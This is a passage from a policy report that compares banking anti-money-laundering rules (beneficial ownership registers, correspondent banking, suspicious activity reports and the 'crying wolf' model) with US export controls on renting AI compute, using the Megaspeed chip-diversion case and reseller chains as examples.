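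There was little time to see whether the American register worked, because FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). About 99.9 percent of companies are now exempt (Randall, *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, 2026). Companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state must generally still report, but only their foreign owners (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

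FinCEN also plans to delete the information Americans have already filed. Banks had hoped to use the database in their own due diligence, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026).

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. According to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN rewrote the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. The Act does let the Treasury exempt classes of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest, so the court may have to decide whether such a class can include almost every company in the country.

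The states also argue that deleting the data would break federal record-keeping rules, and they want the court to block the deletion while the case continues. Sidley says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the data. If the deletion goes ahead and the states later win, companies might have to file again.

### What a compute provider can check

Even before the exemption, a cloud company could not have searched the register, because Congress opened it only to financial institutions and government agencies. A future compute law could have extended that access to cloud companies, but there is no longer an official register of American companies' owners.

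The remaining reporting requirement does not suit export controls well. Suppose an investor in Shanghai wants to rent restricted chips through a company with an American connection. If he registers his Hong Kong company to do business in Delaware, it generally has to report him to FinCEN, but a new company formed in Delaware does not, because it is domestic. Someone with a reason to hide would form the new company, which is hardly more difficult.

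The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects more of data centres and chip exporters than FinCEN expects of banks. They must carry out "robust due diligence" on each customer and look for owners or controllers in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even behind other companies. A bank can accept a plausible ownership certificate, but if a data centre accepts an implausible one, BIS may treat it as having known the truth. Data centres have no better records to consult than banks do.

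The provider has more bargaining power over large customers. It can ask for share registers, a full ownership chart and audited accounts, compare them with foreign registers and commercial databases, and check who pays the bills. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 758 H100s that trigger the remote-access rule would cost about $13 million a year, so several thousand dollars of legal work would add little to the total. The same work would be hard to justify for a $20 server, which may be all a hacker needs.

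### Three tests on the same companies

A provider with a truthful ownership chart still has to know what to look for. FinCEN's 25 percent test identifies individuals and does not restrict anyone. BIS has two tests that identify companies and can lead to a licence requirement.

The Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025, extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on certain other lists, to any company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Without the rule, a listed company can often buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

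The other is the ultimate-parent test in the remote-access rule, which depends on where the customer or the company at the top of its group is headquartered, regardless of whether either appears on a list.

| Case | 25% bank rule | 50% Affiliates Rule, if in force | Ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated owners at 24% each | Customer names only a controller | Applies if at least three owners are listed | Depends on the firm's own headquarters |
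| One parent behind four 24% holdings | Customer names anyone who owns about 26% or more of the parent | Applies if the parent is listed | Applies if the parent has its headquarters in China |
| Chinese firm moves its headquarters to Singapore | No change | No change | Stops applying, unless a parent remains in China |

If the four unrelated owners hold 24 percent each and employees hold the remaining 4 percent, a bank would record only the controller, because no owner reaches 25 percent. The Affiliates Rule would cover the firm if three of the owners were listed, since they would hold 72 percent between them, but not if only two were, since they would hold 48 percent. Under the ultimate-parent test, the firm probably has no parent, because no owner has a majority. A Singapore firm with four unrelated Chinese shareholders could therefore rent chips without a licence, even though they own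 96 percent of it.

Now suppose the four shareholders are holding companies, and one group in Shenzhen owns all of them. Both BIS tests can reach the group through its combined 96 percent. The bank rule works well if one person owns the group, because that person's indirect stake is also 96 percent. But if ten people each own a tenth of the group, they each hold only 9.6 percent of the customer. The bank would again record only a controller, and the Shenzhen group's name doesn't have to appear on the form.

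A compute provider could thus follow the bank's form exactly and still miss the fact that decides whether a licence is necessary. Borrowing only the threshold, and so looking behind only those shareholders with at least 25 percent, would also fail because the provider would stop at the four holding companies. It needs to trace smaller stakes too, and to record companies as well as people.

The relocation is harder to deal with. If an AI developer in Shanghai, owned directly by its three founders, sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary needs a licensed supplier because its parent is still in Shanghai. If the developer instead moves its own headquarters to Singapore, no parent remains in China. A nominal office in Singapore would probably not persuade BIS that the headquarters had moved, but moving the chief executive, the board meetings and the finance department might, even if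 most of the engineers stayed in Shanghai.

After the move, the developer would still have trouble importing chips, because Singapore is one of the five countries for which BIS now requires a licence. It could instead rent them from a data centre in Portugal. The data centre's due diligence should reveal the Chinese founders, but their shareholdings alone would not trigger the licence requirement, and the Affiliates Rule would not apply unless the founders or their company were on a list. BIS could close the gap by adding a test based on where the owners live or which passports they hold. Such a test would also catch a start-up that Chinese emigrants had founded in Singapore and always run there.

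## Customers that resell: correspondent banks and compute resellers

Ownership checks cover only who owns the customer, so they are little help when a data centre's customer is a Singapore company with honest owners that rents the chips to somebody else. Banks have the same difficulty whenever the customer is another bank.

### Holding an account for another bank

Suppose a furniture importer in Tbilisi owes an American supplier $40,000. The importer's bank has no branch in the United States, so it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. The Tbilisi bank takes the money from the importer, and the New York bank sends $40,000 from the Tbilisi bank's account to the supplier's bank. This is called correspondent banking. The New York bank is the correspondent and the Tbilisi bank is the respondent. The correspondent never meets the importer. The foreign company that lends the car-wash owner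 money for a house would probably send its dollars the same way.

A small bank in Yerevan might also route its customers' dollars through the Tbilisi bank's account instead of opening its own in New York. This is called nesting. The New York bank is then two steps away from the person paying, and may not know that the Yerevan bank is involved.

The correspondent bank usually sees the payer's name. Under the US "travel rule", banks must pass on the sender's name and address with any transfer of $3,000 or more, and other countries have similar rules. The correspondent can compare the name with sanctions lists, and can ask questions if a furniture importer starts paying a jeweller every day.

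### What the correspondent has to check

Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires American banks to assess the foreign banks they serve. An American bank must consider which markets the foreign bank serves, what it will use the account for, how long the relationship has lasted, how well the foreign bank's home country supervises it, and its AML record. The American bank then reviews the account periodically to see whether the activity matches what it expected.

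Some respondents need closer scrutiny, including banks whose licence bars them from serving local people or using the local currency. For these, the American bank must find out whether other foreign banks use the account through the respondent, and take reasonable steps to assess the risk they pose. If the respondent's shares do not trade publicly, the American bank must also identify anyone who owns 10 percent or more of it.

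Section 313 bans accounts for shell banks. It also covers indirect service, so the New York bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that the Tbilisi bank is not using its account to move dollars for a shell bank. The New York bank usually relies on a certificate that the Tbilisi bank renews every three years.

Section 319 gives the foreign bank a reason to care who its customers are. If a criminal has $200,000 at the Tbilisi bank, American prosecutors can seize $200,000 from that bank's account in New York without having to trace that money to the criminal. The Treasury or the Attorney General can also subpoena the foreign bank's records. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, the New York bank must close the account within ten business days of receiving official notice.

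A correspondent bank generally does not have to identify the respondent bank's customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) said so in its 2016 guidance on correspondent banking, and the Treasury and US banking agencies took the same view that year. The FATF expects the correspondent to understand the respondent's business and controls, monitor the payments, and ask about any that look unusual. For "payable-through" accounts, which the respondent's customers can use directly, the correspondent must also be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can provide the information on request.

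The weakness of this approach is that the correspondent depends on the respondent's honesty. In 2022 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about the customers and controls of its Estonian branch. The branch had sent about $160 billion through those banks.

### Who can see the end user of a chip

Computing power can pass through as many firms as a dollar payment. The firm that owns the chips often rents space in another company's building, and its customers may rent the chips to others.

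| Firm in the chain | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its direct buyers and server-building partners | Who rents the chips |
| Landlord of the data centre | The tenant and how much power it uses | Which chips are in the racks, and who logs in |
| Operator that owns the chips | Its direct customers, their chip-hours and the addresses they connect from | Whether a customer is reselling |
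| Reseller | The customer that pays it | Whether that customer resells too |

Nothing like the travel rule applies to compute. A training job arrives at the operator's machines without the name of the company that wants the model. The operator may see end users' internet addresses, as it would if they logged in directly, but a reseller can hide them by routing all its customers' connections through its own servers.

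The 2024 cloud proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider could have supplied a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own written customer identification program that met the American standard, and the provider would have had to give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the reseller had no working program or made no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, the provider would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. Resellers would also have reported large training runs to the provider, which would have passed the reports on to Commerce.

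Like section 312, this approach assessed the intermediary and left it to check its own customers. But a foreign bank is subject to its home country's AML law, which a correspondent bank can take into account. Few countries have an equivalent law for cloud companies, so a reseller in Munich would have been bound by contract to apply American rules to its German customers. It was also less clear who would check the customers of a second reseller that bought from the first.

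The 2026 remote-access rule applies further down the resale chain, to a data centre that gives a Chinese company what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. If a Portuguese data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Dutch reseller, and the reseller rents them all to a Shanghai developer, the arrangement needs a licence even though the data centre has no Chinese customer.

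The rule is harder to apply when two resellers use the same data centre. Suppose each rents 500 H100s to the same Shanghai developer. Together the rentals come to 15,832,000 TPP, well over the limit of 12,000,000, but each rental alone is under it. Only the data centre operator can add them up, and only if both resellers name their customers. The rule therefore comes close to requiring operators to identify their customers' customers, which the FATF declined to require of banks.

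BIS may not have clear authority to go this far. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* discusses an earlier chip rule, from January 2026, and argues that making exports depend on the seller's ability to screen users of downstream services comes close to the limit of the bureau's mandate. The same objection seems to apply to the November rule. The Remote Access Security Act would remove this doubt if it became law.

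### Chinese customers abroad

Chinese organisations have rented restricted chips through intermediaries for years. Reuters reported in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (2024) that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 through a Chinese reseller on an Amazon cloud account with A100 and H100 servers. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a server company to an Indonesian telecoms firm, which rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai AI developer. Neither customer needed to own or import a chip at the time. INF Tech's cluster would be roughly seven times the current limit, while the university's budget would pay for 758 H100s for less than a day.

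Megaspeed, a "neocloud" (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips), operated on a much larger scale. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, that it won Nvidia's approval within four days, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A bank following section 312 would have had almost no history on which to judge such a customer.

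The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments say prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but they announce no charge against Megaspeed and refer only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

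Megaspeed also did business with Chinese companies. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025, counting deposits and loans as well as contracts, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity up to 2028. The hardware was subject to US export controls on China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

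These records don't prove a violation. Supplying advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent already required a licence, but renting out time on them in Malaysia generally did not. BIS had issued only a policy statement that, in Gibson Dunn's summary, a licence could be necessary if an exporter knew that a cloud customer would use the chips to train AI. Whether there was a violation therefore depends largely on whether Apex was acquiring machines or renting them, and on what the sellers knew.

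The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed helped move the chips themselves into China. The public evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through partners, which it gave to US officials, was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Chips missing from a count could be in a warehouse, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses. Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. That would put restricted chips in China but would not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied them.

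Megaspeed denies diverting chips and cites inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months. Nvidia says investigators "debunked" the claims in 2025, although the criminal investigation continues. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports both denials and adds that Singapore is investigating the company over corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

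*DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports that BIS added Megaspeed and several of its units to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. BIS could do this without waiting for a trial because listing is an administrative decision and does not require a conviction.

### Reselling access to a model

Some resellers sell access to a finished AI model instead of to chips. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and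 that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

Checks by a compute provider would not reach these attackers, because the provider's customer is the model's developer, which is running its own model for what appear to be ordinary users. The developer is better placed to notice that hundreds of people are using one account. It could limit how much each account can do, or verify users who want help with hacking tools, but an attacker can avoid both measures by running an open model on rented or stolen machines.

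### Asking for the customer's customer

A data centre could require its resellers to name every end user, along with the user's headquarters and ultimate parent. Banks could hardly do this for respondent banks with millions of customers, but large users of compute are few. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts of capacity from a landlord called DayOne, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). That is enough for about 12,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. At most 15 customers could each rent 758 or more of those chips at once, which is a manageable number to check.

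Requiring resellers to name only their large users would leave an obvious loophole, because a reseller could supply another reseller that divides the chips among several front companies. Resellers would therefore also have to name any customer that resells, whatever its size.

Resellers would probably object to giving a client list to a supplier that might approach the clients directly. BIS or an independent auditor could hold the names instead. False names are a bigger problem. If Speedmatrix had listed its clients honestly, it might have named Apex, and a check on Apex's owners would have led to Alibaba. But it could have falsely named a sister company instead. The records that Reuters reviewed include about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, so a landlord might not have found such a client suspicious.

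This remedy is of little use against a hacker who needs one cheap server. Collecting the names of all a reseller's small customers would be expensive and would mostly repeat whatever checks the reseller had done.

### Passing terms down the chain

A supplier can cover small customers more cheaply through contracts that require the reseller to identify its users, refuse prohibited ones, allow audits and put the same terms in its own contracts. The remote-user screening that BIS attaches to H200 licences is one such term.

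A supplier that discovers a breach can stop supplying, but it may not want to lose a large customer. Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile. It says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Stanciuc reports that in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told it did not. That same month, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. If the chips came through partners or other dealers, a ban by Nvidia alone was not enough to stop the supply.

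Contract terms work best when the supplier still controls the machines. Amazon can switch off a reseller's account in minutes, much as a New York bank can close a correspondent account. But a neocloud that owns its chips can keep using them after the manufacturer stops doing business with it, losing only future deliveries, repairs and support. For resellers that depend on an American cloud, governments could strengthen such contracts with rules modeled on Section 319. A reseller would have to answer official requests for records, and the provider would have to cut it off within days if the reseller refused.

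### Refusing to supply resellers

The ban on shell banks is a precedent for refusing some intermediaries outright. Shell banks have no physical presence to inspect and usually no effective supervisor. Compute providers could similarly refuse resellers that have no identifiable staff or premises, or that won't name their large customers.

A ban on all resale would do more harm. Local resellers help universities and small firms that want to pay in their own currency or get support in their own language. Many of these customers could not easily open an account with a distant provider. Banks have caused similar trouble by withdrawing from whole groups of foreign respondent banks.

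DayOne is now ending its contracts with Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) connects the decision to the US listing. By Faisal's account, DayOne began contacting its lenders the day after the listing and will complete the break within 90 days, whereas section 319 gives a bank ten business days. The decision also came about two years after Commerce began investigating Megaspeed. Even after the contracts end, a tenant that owns its servers can move them to another building.

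A general ban would also encourage resellers to describe themselves as something else. A Singapore consultancy might rent 2,000 chips, train a model for a client in Shanghai and send over the finished weights. The client would never log in, and the consultancy could say it had used the chips itself. The 2026 rule appears to cover this case, because it applies to computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company. The rule is less clear about a developer in Singapore that runs its own model and sells the answers to Chinese businesses. If the rule covers that developer, selling a popular chatbot subscription in China could require a licence. Otherwise, a Chinese company could get much of the benefit of restricted chips without renting any.

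## Suspicious activity reports in banking

Checks on customers, owners and resellers mostly take place before business starts. A launderer who passes them may still reveal himself by how he uses the account. Because banks must file suspicious activity reports (SARs), they have to look for such signs and report them to the government.

### What a bank must report

The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions of at least $5,000, whether in one payment or several added together. A bank must report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

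- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise such money.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade BSA rules, for example by structuring.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank has examined the facts without finding a reasonable explanation.

"Reason to suspect" is the most demanding part of the standard. A bank can break the rule even when none of its staff suspected anything, if the facts in front of them should have made them suspicious. The bank also doesn't have to identify a particular crime. If the car wash's takings double in a rainy month and nobody can explain why, that may be enough to require a report.

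The rule covers attempted transactions, so a bank that refuses a suspicious $20,000 transfer still has to report it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists the thresholds that banking regulators add for suspected crimes: any amount if a bank insider is involved, $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect, and $25,000 if it can't. Banks may also report smaller sums voluntarily.

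A bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect, it can take up to 30 more days to identify one. When a crime needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also call law enforcement at once.

### Secrecy, and what a bank may tell its customer

Nobody at a bank may disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. If a customer's business partner subpoenas a SAR for a lawsuit, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. Government officials are under a similar ban.

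The law also protects banks and their staff from liability for reporting a customer and for not telling the customer about it. Suppose the car wash is honest, and its regular Friday deposits come from a contract with a taxi firm. The owner may never learn of the report, and so never get the chance to correct it. If he does find out and sues, the law protects the bank. Without this protection, banks would hesitate to report anything they could not prove. But it also means that a bank loses little more than staff time when it makes a mistaken report.

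In June 2025 banking regulators asked the public how to reduce payment fraud. Some of those who replied wanted to know what staff could tell a customer whose transactions the bank had reported or might report. The regulators and FinCEN answered on 2 September 2026 in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The ban covers the report and its existence, but not the underlying facts. A bank may therefore discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, and it may usually:

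- Ask what a payment is for or where the money came from.
- Say that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity.
- Explain that it rejected a deposit because the cheque looked altered.
- Warn a customer that he may be a "money mule", someone whose account criminals use to move stolen money, with or without his knowledge.

The statement does not change the law, and a bank may still give no explanation. FinCEN and the regulators accept that an informed customer might guess from the bank's explanation that a report exists. A car-wash owner who hears that the bank is closing his account over suspicious cash deposits will know enough to move his money. Explanations help fraud victims, who need to find out quickly why a payment failed, but they are riskier when the customer is the launderer.

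### One report, from alert to investigator

The car wash's bank runs software that detects repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, and it produces an alert after six Fridays with deposits of $9,500. Most alerts don't lead to a report. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found that 19 member banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can contribute to one report, so the share of useful alerts may be higher.

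An analyst compares the deposits with what the owner said when he opened the account, and with the revenue of similar businesses. She notices that most of the money goes to a consulting company with no website. She can ask the owner about it. She may also be able to ask the consulting company's bank, because section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial firms share information about suspected laundering. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 firms had registered, but only about 65,000 SARs that year, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing.

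If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank sends FinCEN a report with a written description of the activity. It keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years. It also continues to monitor the account and may have to report again.

FinCEN's database brings together reports from banks that cannot see each other's files. A second bank may have reported the consulting company's unexplained fees, and a third may have reported the loan from abroad. An investigator who searches for the owner and his companies could find all three reports.

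*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes several ways investigators come across SARs. Teams from federal, state and local agencies periodically review the SARs filed in each of the 94 federal judicial districts. The FBI runs every SAR through its own software and each month emails agents any that bear on their open cases. But fewer than 1 percent of local police agencies had direct access to the database in 2018, so a town detective investigating the dealer might not know about the reports.

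If an agent from IRS Criminal Investigation takes the case, she can ask the bank for the documents behind the SAR without a subpoena. Without the SAR, she might have to use informants or surveillance to find out where the dealer banks, then subpoena one bank after another, which can take months. The prosecutor who later receives the account records may never see the SAR or know that the case began with one. The bank may not hear what happened either. Industry representatives told GAO for its 2019 report *Bank Secrecy Act* that they wanted more feedback on whether the reports they filed were useful.

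### Volumes

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million cash reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower FinCEN figure for the calendar year, 4.105 million, which is about 8 percent more than in 2024. Banks and credit unions filed 2.193 million of these, and other firms, such as casinos and money transmitters, filed the rest. The fiscal and calendar years overlap by nine months, so the dates alone are unlikely to explain the gap of about 700,000, and the two totals probably count filings differently. Both are well above the total of just over 2.3 million that GAO reported in 2020.

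### How much of this gets used

For its 2020 report, GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57 percent replied. An estimated 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 used BSA reports in that work. At least 74 percent of users said they had no other source for the same information, or only a less efficient one. These answers cover cash reports as well as SARs, and anyone who used even one report in the four years counts as a user.

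Studies that trace what happens to reports after filing are much less encouraging. At the banks in the 2018 study that recorded law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to an inquiry. In Europe, banks and other firms filed almost a million reports in 2014, but police investigated only one in ten, according to a Reuters story on a study by the European Union's police agency (O'Donnell, 2017, *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*). TaxLive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework* adds that this share had hardly changed since 2006. According to the National Law Review, current and former heads of national financial intelligence units, the counterparts of FinCEN, told researchers in 2017 that 80 to 90 percent of reports had no operational value to active investigations.

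The American survey and these low rates can both be right. If banks file 1,000 reports and ten investigators each use a different four, then every investigator uses reports, but 96 percent of the reports go unused.

The follow-up rates also miss some uses of the reports. The Bank Policy Institute's figure counts inquiries that the bank received. If an agent reads the SAR about the car wash and then subpoenas only the consulting company's bank, the bank that filed the SAR records no follow-up. The institute's members also have an interest in filing fewer reports. Europol's figure depends heavily on Britain and the Netherlands, which received more than 65 percent of the reports. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, a broader category than suspicious ones, so a smaller share of their reports is likely to lead to an investigation.

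Reports can be useful even if the true rate is low. Suppose one account in 5,000 belongs to a launderer, and one report in 25 points to such an account. An investigator who reads reports would find launderers 200 times as often as one who picks accounts at random. A report can also become useful years later, when its subject turns up in another case. Some reports help clear people. In GAO's survey, 61 percent of those who used BSA reports in investigations had at least occasionally found ones that helped them drop or narrow an inquiry.

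A better test would be to ask what investigators would lose if banks stopped filing their weakest reports. FinCEN calculated that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21 percent and cash reports by 65 percent in 2018. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they feared losing intelligence. The size of a transaction is a poor guide to how suspicious it is, so doubling the thresholds would remove strong reports along with weak ones.

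The latest IRS figures help to separate SARs that start investigations from those that support them. *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (IRS, 2026) reports that 79.7 percent of the investigations IRS Criminal Investigation opened in the 2025 fiscal year had a SAR on the main subject. Only 11.7 percent began with a BSA filing of any kind, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly one investigation in ten. Some of the other SARs may have been filed because of the investigation, since a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer has a new reason to be suspicious.

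FinCEN's own figures mostly measure how much its data is used. Officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, but 61.4 million of those searches came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems, and a search may return nothing. FinCEN also links BSA reports to 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of its active investigations of international terrorism, but a link does not show how much a report contributed.

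About 1,400 people answered FinCEN's latest user survey, and 91 percent of those who search the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity. FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may make the results less useful. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of 2 to 10 percent in the surveys from 2018 to 2022. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticizes FinCEN for presenting user satisfaction as "effectiveness" and argues that the police will always value more information over less. The criticism is fair, because people who get the reports free have no reason to weigh the reports' value against their cost to banks and customers.

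Better evidence would connect reports to case outcomes. A 2021 law told the Justice Department to collect statistics on how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies it contacted supplied these statistics. The department later improved its annual report. It was also developing a shared database through its organised-crime task forces but closed that program in 2025, and GAO still lists its recommendation for government-wide data as open.

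### Why higher fines can make reports less informative

A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a launderer, but not if it reports an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) argues that when this penalty is very large, banks can file so many false alarms that their reports become less useful, much as the villagers in the fable learned to ignore the boy who cried wolf.

His model has a bank, a government and a single transaction that may be laundering. It is easier to follow with many transactions and invented numbers, so suppose that 100 out of 1,000 transactions are laundering.

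1. The bank decides whether to monitor, at a cost of $20 per transaction. Monitoring gives a signal, high or low, that is right 90 percent of the time. The signal is high for 180 transactions (90 laundering, 90 legal) and low for 820 (10 laundering, 810 legal).
2. The bank decides which transactions to report, at a cost of $100 each. It can't tell the government how suspicious each one is. If it has not monitored, it has nothing to report.
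3. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only which transactions the bank reported.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The best result comes when the bank reports only the 180 high-signal transactions. In the model, the government puts more effort into transactions that are more likely to be laundering, so suppose it investigates 90 of the reported transactions and 10 of the others. Half of the reported transactions are laundering, so it catches about 45 launderers.

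For each low-signal transaction, the bank compares the cost of reporting with the fine it risks by staying silent. It will report if

chance of laundering × chance of investigation × fine > cost of a report

Only 10 of the 820 low-signal transactions are laundering, or 1 in 82, and the government investigates 1 in 82 of the 820. The expected fine for not reporting one is therefore the full fine divided by 6,724. If the fine is $500,000, not reporting costs the bank an average of $74, which is less than the $100 cost of a report. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting costs an average of $149, so the bank reports the transaction. The same reasoning applies to all 820, so the government receives 1,000 reports that don't help it identify launderers. If it still investigates 100 transactions, it has to choose them at random, and it catches about 10 launderers.

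| Fine for a missed launderer | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| About $35,000 to $672,000 | Reports high signals only | 180 | 45 |
| Above about $672,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

In this example, an excessive fine is worse than no fine, because the government catches the same number of launderers either way, but with the fine the bank pays for monitoring and reports that achieve nothing.

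The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more, so it is more likely to discover a missed report. If the government investigated 50 percent more, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would drop from about $672,000 to $448,000. Takáts therefore considered the higher fines under the PATRIOT Act an understandable mistake.

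### Remedies, and whether the data fit

The most direct remedy is to lower the fines. Takáts also suggests a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, and so double the fine a bank could face before it reported everything. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make banks more selective. But the fee would be awkward to defend because banks would also pay it on their best reports.

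Regulators have moved closer to the first of these remedies. Morrison Foerster reports that the Federal Reserve's July 2026 proposal, like those of the other banking agencies, would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones. If regulators follow through, banks will have less reason to file weak reports just to protect themselves.

The model probably exaggerates how much weak reports dilute strong ones. It assumes that the government learns only whether a report exists, whereas a real SAR also describes what happened. FBI software can sort millions of these descriptions, which was harder when Takáts wrote. But software that makes reports cheaper to write also makes it easier for banks to file too many, as he warned. Asking banks to grade their own suspicion might help more than a fee, if they could safely give a low grade.

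Takáts found that American data from 1996 to 2004 fitted his theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before the September 2001 attacks and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions in which laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were filing defensively, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

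These figures are consistent with crying wolf but do not prove it. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN issued its first SAR fines in 2002, although broader measures of fines had been rising since 1996. Investigators also had other priorities after September 2001. And a count of laundering prosecutions leaves out the fraud, tax and drug cases in which SARs may have helped.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a more careful test using Italian data. It compared banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This counts against the idea that pressure always makes reporting worse. It is still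 consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps until fines become excessive, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. American banks may have, but testing this would require data on case outcomes, which the US government still does not collect.

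## What a compute provider could treat as suspicious

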